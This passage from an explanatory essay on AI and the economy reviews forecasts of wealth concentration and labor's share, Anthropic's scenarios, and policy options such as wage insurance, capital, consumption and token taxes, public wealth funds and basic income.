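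Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* takes some of its model's inputs from data on how people use Claude. Anthropic develops and sells AI, so it could benefit from making its product look powerful or its effects look manageable. It asked outside economists, including Acemoglu, Autor, Moll and Restrepo, to review a draft, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The paper lists criticisms it has not yet addressed. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, and others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

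The scenarios end in 2030, so they can't show whether any of these changes would last. In Berg and colleagues' model, wages can take decades to recover, so an economy that will eventually recover could look the same in 2030 as one that never will. The scenarios don't go further mainly because their model leaves out robots, which makes its forecasts less credible with each year ahead.

### What forecasters expect

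The survey by Karger and colleagues extends further, to 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Participants gave one forecast without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and others assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

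| Economists' median forecast | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% |
| Labor share | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% (2025) | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4.2% (June 2026) | 5% | 6% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |
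| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% (2025) | 2.5% | 3.5% |

If AI progresses rapidly, surveyed economists expect the typical household to be richer and unemployment to stay moderate, but wealth to become much more concentrated. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Unemployment stays moderate partly because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in this scenario.

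Economists' forecasts for wealth look more like persistent inequality than self-reinforcing inequality. If progress is rapid, their median forecasts put the top tenth's share at 75 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050. The top tenth's wealth would have to grow nearly 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's until 2030, but only about 1.4 points faster after that. In Trammell and Patel's account, this difference in growth rates should widen as automation raises the return on capital. However, the forecasts cover only two dates, and few of the economists may have had a particular growth path in mind.

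If AI progresses rapidly, AI experts also expect the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of wealth in 2050, and they expect labor's share of income to fall further, to 40 percent. Under the same assumption, superforecasters expect the richest tenth to hold only 75 percent of wealth, hardly more than the 74.5 percent they forecast without it.

The labor share may already have fallen below economists' median forecast for 2030, which was 54.3 percent under their main forecast and 52 percent with rapid progress. If the survey's measure matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series, which had similar values in early 2025, the share was below 54.3 percent by mid-2026. The recent rise in prices explains much of the decline, so it is too early to say that the economists were wrong.

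The sample is also a reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and fewer than 150 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had selected for being well known, which included Nobel laureates. Adjusting for differences in experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for views that made people more or less willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

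Economists disagree about the long run mainly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how soon it will arrive. Even within the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for annual growth in 2050 is 1 to 7 percent. The economy would take about 70 years to double at 1 percent growth and about ten years at 7 percent.

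## What each view implies for policy

If automation causes only a short disruption, displaced workers need income and help finding new jobs for a few years. If inequality settles at a higher level, governments have to redistribute income for as long as it stays there. If inequality reinforces itself, they also have to change who owns capital, preferably before ownership becomes very concentrated.

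### Help for displaced workers

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage while someone looks for work, and wage insurance covers part of the difference if their new job pays less. If a worker loses a $50,000 job and takes one that pays $36,000, insurance that covers half the difference adds $7,000 a year. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that an American wage insurance program raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent. The program largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments.

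Retraining is hard to design because nobody knows which jobs will still need people when the training ends. Relocation grants may not help much. After Chinese imports hit American factory towns, most former factory workers stayed, and the cost of moving was probably only one of their reasons.

Temporary aid makes sense if automation lowers wages only briefly. If wages take decades to recover, as in Berg and colleagues' model, a payment that ended after two years would cover little of the loss and would not change who owns the machines.

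### Continuing transfers and wider ownership

If automation permanently lowered labor's share of income from 60 to 45 percent, a government that wanted to make up the difference would have to transfer 15 percent of national income to workers every year. It would also need a new source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a tax on wages can raise, as a fraction of output, is

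labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but only 5 percent when labor's share is 5 percent. American taxes currently raise about 25 percent of output. Once labor's share fell below 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much, even at a rate of 88 percent.

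Annual transfers can limit income inequality indefinitely. They do less to limit self-reinforcing concentration of wealth, because if people spend the money they receive, the largest owners' share of capital can keep rising. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a stake in companies or machines and the income from it. Growiec and colleagues find that it is the only policy in their survey that directly spreads ownership as well as income. They add that people should not be able to sell their stakes, because the rich could otherwise end up owning them again.

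### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose high, progressive taxes on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. A tax on inheritances should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because many people save mainly for themselves.

Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as wages still matter. Suppose savers will provide any amount of capital at an after-tax return of 5 percent, but none below that. If the government takes half the return, capital has to earn 10 percent before tax. Savers let the capital stock shrink until it is scarce enough to earn that much, so workers have fewer machines, produce less and earn less.

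The table shows figures for this example. Capital's share of income starts at 40 percent, 10 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, and the tax applies to capital income after depreciation. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

| | No tax | 50% tax, σ = 1 | 50% tax, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 267 | 165 | 110 |
| Output | 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 51 |
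| Tax revenue | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Wages plus tax revenue | 60 | 58 | 57 |

Workers end up worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that they lose more when machines can easily replace them. In this example, that is true of wages and revenue combined, but wages alone fall slightly less when σ is 2.

The tax does reduce inequality. With σ at 1, the owners' income after tax and depreciation falls from 13 to 8, or by 38 percent, while workers lose 4 percent. This overstates the owners' loss, because they have spent the capital they did not replace. Albrecht's argument therefore gives good reason to expect a capital tax to make workers poorer, but weaker reason to expect it not to limit concentration.

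The result also depends on savers insisting on a fixed return. Moll and colleagues think a weaker response is more realistic, in which case owners would bear part of the tax.

If savers require a fixed return, the objection becomes stronger for a while as labor's share falls. A 1 percent rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 0.7 percent when capital receives 40 percent of income, but by about 4 percent when it receives 80 percent, because a smaller wage bill must absorb a larger cost.

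The objection that workers end up bearing a tax on capital is weak when capital can accumulate without workers. Technology then sets the pre-tax return, so owners can't pass the tax on by making capital scarcer. A fall in wages wouldn't matter much because wages are such a small share of income, and if machines and people are interchangeable, wages don't depend on the amount of capital at all.

Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel contradict themselves, because if saving responds strongly enough to returns to make capital grow explosively, savers can also avoid a tax on capital by saving less. But capital grows without limit only if its return always exceeds what savers require to keep adding to it, and a government can tax part of that excess without stopping accumulation.

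The tax would still slow growth. Suppose capital earns 20 percent after depreciation, savers require 5 percent, and their wealth grows each year by half of any return above that. Without a tax, capital grows by 7.5 percent a year. A 25 percent tax lowers growth to 5 percent, and a 50 percent tax lowers it to 2.5 percent. If people spend the revenue, the 50 percent tax raises twice as much at first, but after 29 years the 25 percent tax raises more. A tax above 75 percent would make the capital stock shrink.

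The best tax rate on capital may change during the transition to automation. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (2024) models workers who vote on a capital tax that funds a basic income. The workers prefer a lower tax during the transition and a higher one in the long run. Compared with a constant tax, varying the rate in this way benefits entrepreneurs even more than workers.

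### Capital that moves abroad

Owners can also avoid a tax by building their next machines in another country, without moving the ones they already have. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year. Capital also moves faster when machines become obsolete quickly. If a country's machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and it attracts no new investment, it has about a third of its capital left after three years.

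Today, the need for workers with the right skills limits where owners can move factories. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but expect this to become harder. Large countries can now pressure tax havens because the havens have small economies. In 2010, for example, the United States overcame Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report American account holders. If growth needed only capital, a haven could attract enough of it to outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

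If countries coordinated a tax on capital, owners couldn't avoid it by moving their capital abroad, but as Albrecht points out, people could still respond by saving less. A government acting alone could base the tax on sales within its borders, because a company can move its factory more easily than its customers. Growiec and colleagues mention this approach as a way to fund universal basic capital.

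### Taxes on consumption, land and AI

A constant tax on consumption raises money without discouraging saving. Suppose it doubles all prices, and capital earns 10 percent. Someone with $100 can buy $50 worth of goods now or $55 worth next year, so waiting still brings 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that reward to 5 percent.

A new consumption tax also falls on existing fortunes, because it reduces what they can buy. Korinek and Lockwood find that in an economy without labor, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would make people's consumption nearly equal without weakening the incentive to save. In practice, evasion and untaxed goods would limit the rate. Once the government reached that limit, some tax on capital income would be worthwhile despite its effect on growth.

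Consumption taxes are much less effective at dispersing ownership. Replacing all current American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. At that rate, someone who earned $10 billion a year from capital and spent $100 million would pay $37.5 million, or less than 0.4 percent of that income. The fortune would keep growing, along with any political influence that came with it. The rich might also postpone spending if they expected a later government to lower the rate.

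Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would not cover that output. In a simple model, they find that people should then tax the AI systems' capital each year at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both problems with capital taxes, since owners can't produce less land or move it abroad. But these taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than about 5 percent of income, a fifth of what American taxes raise now. If land became the scarce input in an automated economy, its share of income would rise and taxing it could raise much more.

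A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, might raise money sooner. Growiec and colleagues expect it to reduce inequality at first, because a few companies own the leading models. Its effect would fade as income shifted from software to hardware.

### Public ownership and basic income

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of everyone. Korinek and Lockwood see it as insurance against uncertainty about AI. If a fund owns 10 percent of a country's capital and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 90 percent, the fund's income rises from 4 to 9 percent of national income without a new tax. If AI has less effect than expected, the fund earns less, but people also have less need for its income.

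People can't easily insure themselves against losing their livelihoods to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), an AI-generated paper, models investors who buy AI stocks as protection against that loss. They can't buy into private AI companies, so their protection is incomplete. This gives the government a reason to transfer income, and that reason becomes compelling if AI produces enough economic growth to outweigh the costs of redistribution.

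Public ownership does not stop concentration by itself. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and private owners reinvest 80 percent of their income. If a public fund with 10 percent of the capital pays out half its income, its share falls to less than 3 percent after 50 years. To keep its share, the fund has to reinvest 80 percent of its income too, so it can pay out only 2 percent of its value each year. The same applies to universal basic capital, unless the government keeps adding to people's stakes.

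A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that profits from AI could fund one worth 11 percent of national output once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation. Even if profits reached that level, a government would still need a claim on them. The payment must also keep up with the economy. If it stayed fixed while average income grew by 5 percent a year, its value relative to that income would fall by more than three quarters in 30 years.

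Some people would rather slow automation than pay those it displaces. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, compare the two policies in a model where machines gradually take over every task. A government can give workers a fifth of national income by taxing away a fifth of what capital produces. It could instead slow automation until labor is scarce enough to earn that share, but this lowers the return on capital by 36 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

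Using Bond and Kremens's rough estimates for the American economy, growth would be about 1.3 percent a year with the tax, 0.4 percent with slower automation, and 2.4 percent with neither. Redistribution is the better policy in this model, as long as the government keeps paying. The choice may not be urgent, since they estimate that automation is currently too slow for capital to end up with nearly all income.

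### Spending rules and private markets

Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could require rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American law already requires of foundations. If capital earns 10 percent a year, a person who has to spend 4 percent of a fortune each year can grow it by at most 6 percent. The minimum would have to rise with the return, because at a return of 20 percent the same rule would allow growth of 16 percent.

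Requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount would limit how fast large fortunes grow, but in an automated economy most of the money they spent would go to other owners of capital. They might also try to count investments, such as research, as spending. Trammell and Patel think poorer people might instead need a maximum on spending, so that they don't use up assets their families will depend on.

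Opening private markets would address unequal returns instead of unequal saving. Governments could make it easier for companies to list on a stock exchange, tax private companies more, or let banks invest deposits in a wider range of assets. The last option could require stronger deposit insurance, which would leave taxpayers with some of the risk. Better access would help only people who already have savings.

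### Acting early or waiting

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which called for urgent preparation. Days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories. Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt but AI may allow only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

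The statement calls for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, but *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the statement is not a policy platform. People who expect a short disruption and people who expect permanent concentration can both sign it.

History gives some support to waiting, because governments have adapted to major economic changes without acting in advance. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes the welfare state, the modern income tax, estate taxes and value added taxes as responses, some of them late, to such changes. But governments made these reforms while they still depended on workers, and owners of capital may be better able to block reform once that dependence ends.

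The cost of acting too early depends on the policy, but even a fairly small risk of entrenched concentration can justify a cheap precaution. The following example uses invented numbers and ignores growth and discounting. Suppose a program to spread ownership costs 1 percent of national income a year for 20 years, or 20 percent of one year's income in total. That money is wasted if concentration would have faded anyway. Suppose also that entrenched concentration would cost most people 10 percent of national income a year for 50 years, or 500 percent in total. A program certain to prevent this would be worthwhile if the chance of entrenchment were above 4 percent. If the program had only a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold would be 16 percent.

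They do not justify a heavy capital tax today. If one reduced growth from 3 to 2 percent for 20 years, the economy would end up about 18 percent smaller than without the tax. That is a large loss to accept to prevent a concentration that might have faded, particularly while Albrecht's objection about wages still applies. Korinek and Lockwood recommend first building up public stakes in AI companies and improving the administration of consumption taxes, and taxing AI capital heavily only in the later stage.

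AI Frontiers also proposes different policies for different phases, starting with wage insurance and retraining, then tax reform, and finally shared ownership of capital. But it cites David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that experiments with universal basic capital should begin now, because ownership would take decades to spread.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and letting more people hold stakes in AI companies through existing investment accounts. At 10 percent, it adds expanded unemployment insurance and incentives for firms to manage displacement gradually. It considers basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing company equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

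Anthropic calls high unemployment the strongest single signal that much of society is missing out, although it also wants governments to watch wages and labor's share of income. Unemployment is a reasonable trigger for unemployment insurance but a poor one for policies that share ownership, because income can shift to owners while unemployment stays low, as it does in one run of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Labor's share of income and the growth of the largest fortunes would be better triggers for ownership policies.
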